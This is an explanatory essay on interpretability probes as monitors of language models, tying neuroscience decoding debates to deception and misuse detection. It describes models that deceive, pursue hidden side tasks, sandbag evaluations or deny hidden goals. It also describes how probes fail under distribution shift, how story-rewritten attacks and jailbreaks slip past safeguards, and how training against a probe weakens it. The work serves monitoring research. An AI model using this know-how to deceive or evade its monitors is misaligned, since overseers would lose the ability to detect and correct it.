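Neuroscientists make a "reverse inference" when they infer a mental process, such as pain, from someone's brain activity. The philosopher Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes two versions. In a functional reverse inference, the activity is supposed to carry out the process. In a predictive one, the activity only has to be a reliable sign of the process, as troponin is of heart damage. Weiskopf objects that many decoding studies make functional claims on evidence that supports only predictive ones.

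Classifiers alone can't show that a signal is a cause, because they aren't trained to find causes. They work just as well when the signal is an effect of what they predict. Weiskopf cites a study that decoded reinforcement from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. This is weak evidence that each of those regions has the function of processing reinforcement, but a researcher who only wanted to predict reinforcement could have used any of them.

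In a brain-machine interface, electrodes record from a paralysed person's brain, often from the motor cortex, and a decoder turns the neurons' firing into the movement of a cursor. Engineers judge the decoder by whether the cursor goes where the person wants. They don't have to show that the rest of the brain uses those neurons' signals in the same way, and after a spinal injury the signals may no longer reach the muscles they once controlled.

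The comparison is somewhat too favorable to monitors. The person can see the cursor go wrong and correct it. Engineers can also recalibrate the decoder by asking the person to aim at known targets, and they often need to because the recordings shift over time. A monitor gets much less feedback, since nobody may ever discover a lie it missed. The person also cooperates with the decoder, whereas a deceptive model or a malicious user may work against the monitor.

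### When to choose a probe over a language model

In practice, the alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the transcript. Josh Engels, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks the language model is usually the better choice, but lists four reasons why a probe is sometimes better.

The first is efficiency. The monitored model has already computed its activations, so a probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. According to Engels, only probes that run on the model producing the text have this advantage. The *AgentDecept* probe lacks it because GLM-4.7-Flash has to process each Gemini transcript from scratch.

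Engels's second reason is safety. If a model may be lying, or may have noticed that it is being tested, its written output is poor evidence, and its activations might reveal more. The third is elicitation, since labelled examples can sometimes convey a distinction that is hard to describe in a prompt. The fourth is calibration, because a model may have good information about how likely a statement is to be true but report its confidence badly.

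None of these reasons requires the model to use what the probe reads, but the safety reason requires more than accuracy. If the text reveals nothing, the probe has to read something about the model's own state. A probe that only summarised the transcript would find nothing that a careful reader couldn't. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) tests this by comparing monitors that receive a deception probe's score for each token with monitors that don't. It describes the gains from existing probes as "weak but encouraging".

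### How much deception the probes catch

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ran an influential early test of deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on two simple datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and the other using short role-plays. They tested whether the probes transferred to more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat.

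Even so, they judged this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". The 1% figure comes from chat unrelated to deception, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest answer about a suspicious trade.

Hollinsworth and colleagues made the negative cases harder. In the SHADE-Arena tests, an agent works on a user's task while following an instruction to complete a hidden side task. The researchers counted a step as positive only once the agent had begun the side task. Earlier steps and all steps of the honest runs counted as negative, so a probe that merely detected the instruction would have flagged many negative steps. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

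The best AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on a second set of agent tasks, BashArena. The strongest text monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gaps were much larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

Part of this lead may exist because the text monitors could not see the agent's system prompt. But the best probe also beat the agent's own tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" to the inserted question, which was based on the same context as the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, which makes the results at those thresholds a little optimistic.

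They also tested lies that no reader could detect from the text. Two versions of a model denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. A probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. The probe therefore often detects something about the model itself, as Engels's safety reason requires. But it did no better than the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No", with a median AUROC of 0.908 compared with 0.913 for the probabilities.

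The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979 but missed many falsifying runs at low false-alarm rates. It caught 21 of 37 at a 2% rate and only 7 at 1%. These rates also understate how often the probe would flag an honest run, because *AgentDecept* counts catches per run but false alarms per neutral turn, and its runs average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs, and a 2% rate would do so in about 28%. At a 5% rate, the probe caught all 37 falsifying runs, but by the same calculation it would also flag more than half of the honest ones.

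### Probes in deployed systems

Harmful requests are rare, so even a good probe raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it flags 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking all of them would be intolerable, but the developer can send them to a second classifier that needs more compute. If that classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system blocks about 86 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones, and the second classifier processes only about 1% of the traffic. It can't catch the five harmful exchanges that the probe missed, because it never receives them. These figures assume the two classifiers' errors are unrelated.

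Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that works this way. A linear probe screens all of Claude's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of a probe and a separate language-model classifier. The system mainly targets help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on scores averaged over a sliding window of tokens, so that one stray token could not flag a whole exchange. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It adds roughly 1% to compute use. People paid to break it made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

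Anthropic compares what the probe picks up to "Claude's gut intuitions". In Weiskopf's terms, this comparison suggests a functional claim, but the detection results support only a predictive one. The results would be the same if the probe picked up a by-product that Claude never uses.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for two models, Sol and Terra. Activation classifiers run while the model writes. If they predict harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives no separate figure for the activation classifiers,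 so their contribution is unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute had unusually detailed access to the safeguards. In every round of testing it found, often within hours, cybersecurity jailbreaks that worked across many requests.

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyber attacks, drawing on experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and otherwise passes the prompt to a language model. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%.

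A probe can also detect misuse much better than a language model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe carries a running summary of the conversation from token to token. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of agent transcripts to teach it to flag a harmful request but not the refusal that follows. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, it caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on Kimi K3. This way of counting false alarms is stricter than the one in *AgentDecept*, because a false alarm anywhere in a transcript counts against the probe.

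The same labelling procedure produced the training and test labels, which may explain some of the gap. Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would have cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But attackers in a replay can't change tactics in response to the probe.

### Does a probe on unused information fail sooner?

Everyone agrees that a monitor must work on data that differ from its training data, but they disagree about whether a probe is more likely to do so if it reads information that the model uses.

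The two-value model shows why it might be. The model's output depends only on a, while the probe's score, a + 8b, comes mostly from b. Suppose the relationship between b and the concept c reverses in new data, so that b = −2c + noise. The probe then gets c wrong more than 99.9% of the time, although the model behaves exactly as before. A probe that read a could not fail this way while the output stayed the same, because the output is computed from a. The same problem arises in less artificial cases, such as when a probe relies on a tag in the prompt and fails once the tag disappears.

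But in the same model, b indicates c much more reliably than a does on the original data, which is a reason to prefer unused information. A monitor should read a to predict what the model will do, and b to establish a fact about the input, such as whether a request is harmful, as long as b stays reliable.

A direction that the model uses can also be ambiguous. A direction for "this statement is false" might affect the output when the model lies, when it writes fiction and when it corrects a user's mistake. If users began to make more mistakes, a lie-detecting probe on that direction would raise more false alarms, even though the model used the direction every time.

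The model may also stop relying on a direction, or start relying on a different one. In the maze experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's moves began to depend measurably on a particular direction only after further training. The result of a causal test may therefore not hold for the next version of the model. Training a model against a probe's score could also weaken the link between the score and the behaviour, whether or not the model used the direction beforehand.

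Some failures on new data have little to do with either argument. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts that could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
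| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The linear probe collapsed because it averages scores across tokens. If a 100-token attack scores +10 per token inside 900,000 tokens of text that mostly score −1, the average is about −0.999, so the attack barely changes it. Taking the highest-scoring short window instead preserves the signal. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks, but only 1.3% after training on long prompts, so the information was already decodable. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether Gemini uses that information, and they could fix the probe without knowing.

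A probe can also seem to fail because the model's state has changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. At a threshold set for 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users. They suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may, in a sense, "believe" that it has no such goal. If so, the probe is right not to flag those denials as lies. But an auditor who tested only the free version would wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden goal.

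### A direct comparison of used and unused information

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, come closest to testing the dispute. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer questions correctly in five tasks, one of which is deciding whether a price falls between two limits. For each task, they relied on earlier research into the model's steps and used DAS to find the part of the activation that holds an intermediate result. They call these parts causal variables and the remaining directions background variables.

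They trained probes on the original prompts and tested them after two changes to each task, such as adding typing errors, switching language or rephrasing the question. Averaging their published AUROC scores gives these results:

| What the probe reads | Original prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal variables | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Background variables | 0.73 | 0.68 |

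The probes on causal variables did best both before and after the changes, and Huang and colleagues conclude that features the model uses are more robust. That conclusion is broader than the averages support, because the causal probes lost more accuracy than the background probes (0.12 compared with 0.05) and kept a smaller share of their advantage over guessing (70% compared with 78%). The background probes were worse after the changes mainly because they had been worse from the start.

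Comparing probes on the causal variables with probes on the last token is more informative, because their AUROCs on the original prompts were almost equal, and the same in four of the five tasks. In two of those four, their scores also stayed nearly equal after the changes. In the other two, the price task and one about recalling facts, the causal probe did better after every change, averaging 0.85 compared with 0.78. This is some evidence that knowing what the model uses can help someone choose a more robust probe. But it isn't a clean comparison of used and unused information, because the model may also use the information at the last token.

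Huang and colleagues got the best predictions for eight of the ten changes from a method that doesn't use a probe. They patched the causal variable from a new prompt into runs on earlier prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the model still produced the right result. But this requires several extra runs of the model for every prompt, while probes are attractive as monitors because they need little compute.

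Huang and colleagues also found representations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A deception monitor could have the same problem, because a model may need to represent the truth both to report it and to contradict it. A direction that represents the truth could then be essential to every answer and still not distinguish lies from honest answers.

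All of these results concern correct and incorrect answers, and they may not hold for deception or misuse. A direct test for a safety concept would take two equally accurate probes, one reading a direction that the model uses and the other a direction that it ignores, and compare their errors after the data change. Causal tests of deception directions show whether a direction affects the output, and the Gemini results show how probes' errors change on new data, but neither shows both.

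## What probe accuracy at each layer does and does not show

A causal test takes many extra runs of the model, so researchers often start by training a probe at every layer and finding the layer where it is most accurate. This result is useful for choosing which layer a monitor should read. Many researchers also take that layer to be where the model represents the concept, or even computes it, but the evidence for this interpretation is much weaker.

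### How researchers make and read the curve

Researchers train one probe per layer on the same labelled examples, score all the probes on the same held-out examples, and plot accuracy against depth. They start at layer 0, the token embeddings, which are the tokens' original lists of numbers before any attention module or MLP has acted. (Neuroscientists make similar curves with time in place of depth.)

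*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) plots two curves of probe accuracy by layer for Gemma 3 1B. The first set of probes distinguished positive from negative adjectives and was tested on adjectives that did not appear in the training sentences. Accuracy was 100% at layer 0 and never fell below about 96%. The probes did not need any computation from later layers, because the model's embeddings already place "glorious" near "wonderful".

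For the second curve, Leung added "not" to some sentences, so that "wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. Together, the two positive phrases contain the same words as the two negative ones. A score that sums a contribution from each word therefore gives both pairs the same total, so it can't place both positive phrases above both negative ones. Probe accuracy was 50% at layer 0, 73% at layer 4, 97% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 8.

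The rise shows that the early layers combined the two words into something a linear probe can read. Leung does not claim that Gemma computes negation at layer 8, because the curve doesn't show which components compute it, and the information may exist earlier in a form the probe misses.

### Why a good score may owe little to the layer

In Leung's first curve, a probe can identify the label from the words of the prompt. How well a probe can do this may depend on how researchers prepare the activations. According to *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for the concept "ambition" in Llama-3-8B was right 87% of the time on the average of the layer-0 embeddings, but close to chance on the last token's embedding alone.

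Probe accuracy can also stay high because information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) tried to distinguish information that is merely carried forward from information that the network recomputes, using a vision transformer, which treats small squares of an image as tokens. Sanghavi replaced the activation's component along the direction of a probe for distance from the camera with its value from another image, then measured how much the outputs of probes at later layers shifted. After a change at a middle layer, 76% of the shift remained one layer later. After a change at an early layer, less than 5% remained within two layers.

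Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer. But a signal that the stream carries forward unchanged would also seem to fade if the later probes read different directions. The experiment measured probe scores rather than the network's output, so it doesn't show which layer's signal the network uses.

Probes can also work well on an untrained network, as the date probe did on Pythia before training. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, random vectors for up to 4,096 words are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear probe can then memorise the label of each word without using anything the model has learned. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) probed networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. For half of the models, probes on an untrained copy classified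 sleep stages and emotions at least as well as probes on the trained model.

The peak may also be partly due to chance. Suppose probes at 32 layers each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests them on 100 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 88% on average, and chance alone would determine which layer it was. Neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller. Jeon and colleagues found that choosing the layer by its test score raised the best result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. This choice also reversed the comparison between the best layer and the output layer in 9 of 36 cases.

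Choosing the best layer on the same data used to report its score biases that score upward, but the bias can be small. It was 0.001 to 0.019 in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026). Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on separate data. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for 50 different splits of the data. The selected layer was layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and another layer in the rest. The average AUROC was 0.881, with an uncertainty of 0.008, so the score was much more stable than the choice of layer.

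### What each control rules out

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

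On real tags, a linear probe of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% and a larger nonlinear probe scored 97.3%. On random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the larger one 92.8%, so the larger probe's accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity (accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random tags) instead of accuracy also changed which layer looked best. The table gives the linear probe's results as percentages, including its results on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings.

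| What the probe reads | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has the highest probe accuracy, and layer 2 barely beats a network that has learned nothing from context, but layer 2 clearly has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read at layer 1, and that the probe there relies on it more.

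However, selectivity depends on the representations as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored from 65% to 76% on random tags, depending on the representations it was given. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after finding that accuracy on a control task fell substantially in an untrained model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation because it gives each word only one tag, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

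Researchers can adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes predicted success just by detecting how far into the reasoning an activation came from. It shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat this control. But a random-label control can't show whether a prompt's wording reveals the real label. Leung's sentiment probes easily passed a random-label control.

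A classifier that reads only the text does test for this. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) credits a probe only with the margin by which it beats both such a classifier and the most common label. For safety concepts, this margin varies a lot:

- For sycophancy, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a text classifier came within 0.01–0.03 AUROC of the probe in a Gemma model and within 0.03–0.08 in a Llama model.
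- For unsafe prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) scored 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier. On an independent set of prompts, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640.
- For the point at which a model's reasoning commits it to deception, text classifiers were near chance in *The Point of No Return* (2026), while activations carried a useful signal.

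These text classifiers mostly count words and short phrases, so a probe that beats them may still be reading only what the text means.

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide information that a layer adds. Suppose each word has one of two tags. For 80 words out of 100, the word alone determines the tag, and for the other 20, both tags are equally likely. A probe on word identity gets 90 right on average. A probe on activations that encode only the tags of the 20 ambiguous words gets those 20 right, plus about 40 of the others by guessing. It scores 30 points below the baseline, even though the activations contain the information that word identity doesn't provide.

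*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) solves this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activation. In the example, the second probe gets all 100 right, so the activation adds 10. With this method, the advantage of ELMo's layer 1 over layer 2 for coarse part of speech shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02. In RoBERTa, a later model, the part-of-speech information already available at layer 0 decays, but the information that the model computes from context lasts much deeper into the network. Ordinary probing had suggested that part-of-speech information as a whole decays in the later layers.

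Probing an untrained network as well shows how much of a probe's score comes from training. Sanghavi's probe for object edges reached an average precision of 0.833 at layer 5 (1 is perfect), while a probe on an untrained copy of the network stayed near 0.60 from layer 3 onwards, so the network had learned much of what the probe detected.

A probe can pass strict controls and still read something the model doesn't yet use. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia-6.9B through training as it chose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". By training step 512, a probe on the final activation could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while control probes on the prompt's words or on random numbers were near chance. Yet the model chose between the two verbs at chance.

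### A vision transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compare a decoding curve with a causal one. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid, and it learned to do this perfectly. The network gives its answer from an extra token, CLS, which gathers information from the image tokens.

One experiment used pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and one with A alone, and patched tokens from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Patching B's token into the one-object run changed the model's count from 1 to 2, but only at early layers, where the patch is much like pasting B into the image. At middle layers, patching A's token also changed the count from 1 to 2. Since A is in both images, this patch would have had no effect if the token described only A, so the token must have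 picked up information about the rest of the image.

Huang and Chang then trained probes to read the total count from each kind of token.

| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Weak probe; patching changes the answer | Probe above 90%; patching has no effect |
| CLS | Probe reaches about 90%; patching has no effect | Accurate probe; patching changes the answer |

The object tokens are easiest to decode at layers where they no longer affect the answer. They can't affect it at the very end of the model, because the answer comes from CLS and no attention module remains to move information from the other tokens to it. The null result from patching CLS at middle layers is less conclusive. Attention is probably still moving information into CLS at that point, so the unpatched object tokens could restore the original count.

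Low probe accuracy on the middle-layer object tokens doesn't show that those tokens lack readable information. Each probe had to pick the exact count from ten options, after training on about 750 images with one token from each. The tokens may hold cruder information than an exact count. When Huang and Chang patched a rectangle's token from a three-object image into an image of the rectangle alone, the model's answer rose to 2 but never to 3. A probe for whether the image contains any other objects might have done well at the same layers.

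### Chameleon and BAGEL

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave text-only questions to models trained on images and text. The models had to either determine from directions whether a walk ended where it began or evaluate a logical expression. They computed the difference between a model's average representations of text and of images, then removed that direction as the model answered.

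In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full activation could distinguish the two kinds of question perfectly at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since only one kind contains words like "left" and only the other contains words like "True". The effect of removing the direction, however, varied widely by layer. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the walks by 27.6 points and raised it on the logical expressions by 5.6. The loss on the walks was at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4 and about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, and there was no loss at layer 20.

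A probe restricted to the removed direction reached 100% at layer 5, so Zhang and colleagues say that decoding and causal effect coincide there. They coincide only loosely, because this probe also averaged 98% over layers 7 to 15, and probes on random directions did nearly as well. As in the date experiment, the removal must have disturbed more than the relevant information, because accuracy on the walks fell from 42% to about 14%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing yes or no. However, the logical answers were unharmed, which is evidence against general damage.

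BAGEL has one route for understanding images and another for generating them, and each gives its own direction. A probe on the full activation was again almost perfect at every layer. A probe restricted to the understanding route's direction did best in the last three layers, with accuracies of 70–74%, but it was clearly better than random directions only at layer 27. Removing part of that direction over layers 21 to 27 did not hurt performance on the spatial questions more than on the others.

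That null result applies only to partial removal of one direction, since Zhang and colleagues removed 30% of it in one test and 50% in another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test necessity. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from the understanding route, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial questions and by 32.3 on the others, so the model depends on something in that route, but not specifically for spatial reasoning. Removing half of the generation route's direction lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 16.8 points more than on the others.

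In text-only models, the layers where a concept is easier to decode are sometimes, but not always, the layers where patching has more effect. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), patching a direction for a number's digit count changed Llama-3-8B's confidence by 0.621 at layer 5 but by only 0.018 at layer 16, where the categories are more distinct in the activations. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe for gender-associated wording peaked at layer 5, and patching had its largest effects at layers 0 to 7. That agreement is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe detects, because replacing an early activation is close to replacing the prompt.

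*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer for its probes separately from the layers for steering, because the best layer for reading a concept may be a poor place to change it.

### What each combination supports

A decoding result and a causal result are comparable only if they concern the same token, layer and property. The table applies only if they meet this condition, the probe has been checked against the controls above, and random or unrelated changes don't have the same causal effect.

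| Probe accuracy | Causal effect | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The activation carries the information, and the output depends on something in it | Whether the output depends on the probe's direction, and whether an earlier layer computed the information |
| High | Low | The information is present, but changing this copy is not enough to change the output | Whether the model used it earlier, or uses another copy |
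| Low | High | Something in the activation matters to the output | Whether it is a cruder version of the concept, a form the probe can't read, or something else |
| Low | Low | Neither method gives evidence that the concept matters here | Whether both methods missed it |

For a safety concept, high probe accuracy with a low causal effect is the easiest combination to misread. Before concluding that a model does not use the information a deception probe decodes at layer 40, researchers would need to repeat the patch at earlier layers and other tokens.

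## Evidence from behaviour and from what later stages read

Researchers can also look for evidence of use without disturbing the system. If a system uses a signal, natural variation in that signal should correlate with variation in the system's answers, errors or speed, and some later component should read the signal. Neuroscientists have developed the behavioural test most fully, mainly in experiments where people sort pictures into two categories.

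### Distance from the boundary

A linear classifier draws a boundary through the space of possible brain-activity patterns and assigns each pattern to a category by which side it falls on. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics*, point out that signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, describes a human observer in the same way. The observer receives noisy evidence and chooses a category by which side of a boundary the evidence falls on.

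Evidence near the boundary is ambiguous. Suppose that evidence x averages +1 for animals and −1 for objects, with a standard deviation of 1, and that both are equally common. Then

log odds that it is an animal = 2x

At x = 0.2 the odds are about 1.5 to 1, and at x = 2 they are about 55 to 1. People usually take longer to decide when the evidence is weak, so if their decision depends on the pattern that the classifier reads, they should answer faster for pictures farther from the classifier's boundary. The distance-to-bound method therefore predicts a negative correlation between distance and reaction time.

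In *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015) used the method to study when the brain reads out a category. They recorded 29 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity, and analysed the recordings in 20-millisecond steps. The participants saw 24 pictures, half of them of animate things. In some blocks they judged whether the picture showed something animate, and in others they ignored the picture and judged whether a letter printed on top was a vowel or a consonant.

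The classifier beat chance from 60 milliseconds after the picture appeared and did best between 120 and 240 milliseconds. When all the pictures were analysed together, their distance from the classifier's boundary predicted reaction time at many points from 60 milliseconds on, but not at 160–180 milliseconds, within the classifier's best period. The classifier still did well then because animate and inanimate pictures lay on opposite sides of the boundary, but the animate ones were bunched at similar distances from it. Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson suggest that the brain might not be using the information at that moment. The bunching makes this hard to tell, because distances that barely vary can't correlate strongly with reaction time.

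Distances recorded during the letter task still predicted how fast people judged animacy, but not how fast they classified the letters. The link was therefore specific to animacy, and it held even when the recordings were made while people weren't judging animacy. However, for animate pictures the link also appeared from 380 milliseconds onwards, a period that includes time after the average response at 469 milliseconds. Activity after a response can't have made that response faster, so a correlation with reaction time doesn't by itself show which activity led to the decision.

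### Decodable areas that do not predict answers

Researchers can use errors instead of reaction times, as Williams, Dang and Kanwisher did in 2007 with people who judged shapes in an fMRI scanner. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a classifier could decode the shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a region that responds to objects. Decoding from LOC succeeded only when people answered correctly, while decoding from the early areas succeeded whether or not they did. This suggests that only the pattern in LOC guided the answers, but a lapse of attention could also weaken that pattern and separately cause a mistake.

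Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) mapped the difference across much of the brain in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*. They trained a classifier on each small cluster of voxels in two sets of brain scans, each from 15 people. They then checked whether the distance of a picture's brain response from the classifier's boundary predicted how fast other people, recruited online, categorised that picture.

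| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second set | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

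The link between distance and speed became more widespread towards the later stages of the ventral stream, the visual pathway most involved in recognising objects. The voxel counts probably exaggerate the gap between decodable and usable information, because the second set had only 27 animate pictures and a correlation across so few points can easily miss a real relationship. Grootswagers and colleagues also warn that the brain may pool information over a larger area than their clusters, or use it in another task.

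For scenes, the relationship between decoding and behaviour depended on the task. In *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025) scanned 29 people looking at 60 photographs of places. A classifier could tell man-made scenes from natural ones in early visual cortex, the lateral occipital complex (LOC) and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), a scene-processing area. In early visual cortex and LOC, but not in PPA, a scene's distance from the classifier's boundary predicted how quickly people categorised it. Singer and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the objects in the scenes instead of the spatial layout.

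When people had to report the colour of a small cross on top of the photograph, the correlation reversed. They answered more slowly when the scene had a stronger category signal, perhaps because such scenes drew attention away from the cross. But a small area of right occipital cortex showed a reversed correlation even when people were categorising the scenes, which the method doesn't predict. Singer and colleagues say this could be an artefact of where the classifier places its boundary.

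### Pictures as a common cause

In both of these fMRI studies, the brain activity came from one group of people and the reaction times from another. The correlations therefore reflect differences between the pictures, such as size, colour or typicality. These differences may separately affect the speed of the decision and the activity in a brain area that the decision doesn't use.

Singer and colleagues found some evidence that features of the images contribute to the link. They also trained classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks and measured each photograph's distance from these classifiers' boundaries. These distances accounted for part of what the brain distances and reaction times had in common, most strongly at the networks' intermediate layers. The brain may well use the same visual features to decide, though not necessarily through the brain area that was decoded.

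### Probe scores among prompts with the same label

Most language models have no direct equivalent of reaction time when they give a one-token answer, because every token passes through the same number of layers. Researchers can instead measure the gap between the logits of the two possible answers. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), answers with a larger gap were more likely to be correct at the same level of difficulty. As signal detection theory predicts, the gap widened on correct answers and narrowed on errors as the evidence grew stronger, in all but one combination of model and task.

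The gap can also vary when a model makes almost no mistakes. In five of the six models in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, it was larger for pairs of numbers with different digit counts than for equally spaced pairs with the same digit count.

Researchers can apply the method to a probe by taking prompts with the same true label and testing whether the probe's score predicts the model's answer, logit gap or errors. They need to hold the label fixed because an accurate probe and a competent model will agree most of the time even if the model never uses the information the probe decodes.

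For example, suppose a model judges 500 true and 500 false statements, and a probe gives each one a high or low score for truth.

| Statement | Probe score | Number | Model answers "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | High | 450 | 360 (80%) |
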